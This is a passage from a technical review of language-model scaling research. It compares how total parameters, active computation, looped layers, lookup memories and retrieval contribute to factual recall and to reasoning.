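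Abnar and colleagues gave both quantities a place in the additive formula:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ).

N is the total number of parameters and S is the sparsity, so (1 − S)·N is roughly the number of active parameters. With unlimited data, only the b/D^β term disappears, so the size floor depends on both the total number of parameters and the share of them the model uses.

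The formula explained 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but only 68% in held-out runs with 98% sparsity. Its fourth term is also hard to take literally, because it depends only on sparsity and its fitted value is smaller for sparser models. This implies that a dense network with unlimited parameters and data would still do worse than a sparse one. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* avoids this by assuming that the irreducible loss is a property of the text and doesn't change with the number of experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* keeps the term, which it calls a "sparsity floor", and reports tight fits to its own runs. The formula in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses total parameters, active parameters, tokens, the number of experts each token uses, and the share of those experts that serve every token. It fitted better than earlier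 formulas refitted to the same runs.

One theoretical result points the other way. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a bound on the error in which the part due to limited size shrinks as

N_act^(−2β/d),

where N_act is the number of active parameters, d the dimension of the data and β the smoothness of the function to be learned. Idle experts don't reduce this part at all. They appear only in a penalty for learning where to send tokens, which grows with the logarithm of their number and shrinks with more data. But this is an upper bound, so real models can do better, and the measured benefit of idle experts suggests that they do.

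### More computation from the same parameters

A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next one. Four passes take about as much computation as one pass through four times as many layers, but the number of parameters stays the same.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* applied Allen-Zhu and Li's biography test to networks with 1 million to 40 million parameters. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times, so the extra computation did not increase how much they stored.

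It did help networks use what they had stored. In another test, networks had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing down any steps. The table shows their accuracy on the longest expressions, which had 24 operations.

| Distinct layers | Passes | Layers run per token | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 92.2 |
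| 6 | 1 | 6 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 34.8 |

A network that applied three layers four times did far better than one with twelve different layers, using the same computation and about a quarter of the parameters. The task suits looping because it requires few facts and repeats the same operation. The paper suggests that sharing layers also makes such procedures easier to find, since the network doesn't have to learn them separately at each depth. Looped networks also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain three invented facts together, such as who teaches the instructor of a certain person's teacher.

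The same group trained Ouro, a pair of looped language models, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes, the version with 1.4 billion parameters scored 78.9% on GSM8K, against 72.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. On MMLU's exam questions, it scored only 67.4%, against 73.2% for Qwen3. This looks like a trade of knowledge for reasoning, but the two models learned from different text, and four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion.

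Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, controlled for computation. All their networks run 20 layers per token, but some consist of 20 different layers and others repeat a shared middle block two, four or eight times. To measure what a repetition is worth, they replaced N in the additive formula with

N_eff = N_once + r^φ · N_loop,

where N_once counts the parameters used once, N_loop those in the repeated block, and r the passes through that block. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones. If it were 0, repetition would achieve nothing. A fit to 116 runs gave 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

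A looped network with 410 million parameters and four passes does as much computation per token as an ordinary network with 1 billion parameters, but it performs like an ordinary network with 580 million. On a logarithmic scale, the added computation therefore closes about two fifths of the gap between 410 million and 1 billion, and closing the rest takes distinct parameters. In a check with about 20 times the largest budget used for the fit, the looped network's loss was still 0.061 nats higher than that of its ordinary counterpart.

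The value of φ depends on the design. Improving how information passes from one repetition to the next raised φ to 0.65. A common shortcut that skips part of the training computation for early repetitions lowered φ to 0.38, even though it also lowered the loss by freeing computation for more text.

Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted φ separately to different kinds of question, and got 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension. The results for mathematics and reasoning puzzles were too noisy to use. The ordinary network was best on factual questions at every budget, as expected if facts need distinct parameters. But the value of 0.58 suggests that computation also contributes to recall, since φ should otherwise be close to zero for those questions.

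The biography test doesn't necessarily contradict this. It measures how much a network can hold after 1,000 exposures to each fact, whereas a language model trained briefly on web text is exposed to many facts only a few times. Extra computation may help the model learn more from each mention without increasing how much it can hold. It may also help the model guess plausible answers, which improves its score on factual questions even if it never learned the facts.

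### Storage with almost no computation

Lookup memories come closest to adding storage alone. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) describes a memory made of a long list of trainable entries, each with a key and a value. For each token, the network computes a query, finds the keys most similar to it, and adds up their values, giving the closest matches the most weight. Comparing the query with every key would be slow, so each key combines two half-keys from separate lists. Searching two lists of 1,024 half-keys covers about a million entries.

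The memory helped most with facts. A dense model with 373 million parameters scored 17.7 on TriviaQA. Adding a memory that brought the total to 1.4 billion parameters raised the score to 28.1, above the 24.9 of a dense model with 720 million. A mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 19.9, but Berges and colleagues trained it with one method of assigning tokens to experts and tested it with another, which may have lowered its score. When they enlarged the memory of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to 128 billion parameters, the model's factual accuracy kept rising and approached that of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times the computation.

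In a larger model, with 8 billion ordinary parameters and 64 billion in the memory, the gains were greater after 200 billion training tokens than after 1 trillion. Berges and colleagues take this as a sign that memory helps a model learn facts faster. If so, a design meant to add storage also increases how much a model learns from each example. Performance on programming tasks also improved. But the memory replaces feed-forward layers, and performance declined when the researchers replaced more than three.

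The lookup table in Cheng and colleagues' model is simpler. The last two or three tokens determine which rows the model reads, so it needs no search. The model then uses the surrounding text to decide how much weight to give the result. Because the addresses are known in advance, the table can sit in cheaper memory outside the main processor. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed text generation by less than 3%.

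Experts and the table work best together. With total and active parameters fixed, the loss was lowest when the table got 20–25% of the idle parameters and experts got the rest. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, this split lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. Giving the table much more raised the loss again.

In the last column of the first table, adding a lookup table of stored phrases raised scores by 5.0 points on BBH, which tests reasoning, but by only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which test factual recall. Storage therefore seems to be useful for more than facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that the lookup table takes over some of the model's computation. An ordinary model takes about six layers to work out that the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" refer to one particular person. A model that can look up common phrases can use those layers for other things. Consistent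 with this, the internal signals after layer 5 of the model with the lookup table most resembled those after about layer 12 of the model without it.

The model still relied on the table for facts. Switching it off after training cut scores on factual tests to 29–44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93% of theirs. The researchers caution that the model had never trained without the table, so removing it may also harm the model in other ways.

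### When the loss is equal

Comparing sparse and dense models that predict text equally well is another way to separate storage from computation. Abnar and colleagues found that such models did about equally well on tests of world knowledge and language understanding, but the denser ones, which do more computation per token, were better at reading comprehension. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* reports that among models with equal training loss, those that used more computation per token were better at reasoning. According to Abnar and colleagues, *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that adding experts keeps improving memorization, while reasoning levels off below that of dense models with the same total number of parameters.

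Computation per token therefore matters more for reasoning than its effect on the loss indicates. Stored parameters matter for reasoning too, because adding them lowers the loss, and Cheng and colleagues' model with experts far outperformed the dense one on GSM8K. The roles of parameters and computation are more distinct for facts, because networks need parameters to store them and looping adds none.

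A model can also make up for low computation per token by writing out its reasoning, since each additional token brings more computation. Abnar and colleagues tested this with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K. A mixture-of-experts model gained more accuracy per word of reasoning than they expected of a dense model with the same number of active parameters. They had only one mixture-of-experts model to test.

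### Storage outside the parameters

Retrieval means looking up documents while answering, which keeps facts outside the parameters. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. For each test question, a search program picked five passages from a separate store of text and placed them before the question.

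With one token of stored text per parameter, the models typically got 91% of the largest improvement seen with any store, and stores up to 20 times larger added little. A store of 30 million tokens contains few of the facts that a test might cover, so some of the benefit probably comes from related wording or background in the passages rather than from the exact fact.

For models with at least 728 million parameters, Singh and colleagues also compared stores of new text with stores of text from the models' training data. The training text provided 72–92% of the benefit of the new text. So the models had already been trained on most of what helped them, but could not make full use of it from their parameters alone. They may have lacked the capacity to store it, or they may have learned too little from it during training.

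Whether retrieval helps small or large models more depends on the measure. On most tests, it raised the probability of the correct answer more for small models, but on multiple-choice tests it raised accuracy more for larger models that had trained on more text. Reading a retrieved passage also takes computation, and a small model may assign the right answer a higher probability without being able to rule out the wrong ones.
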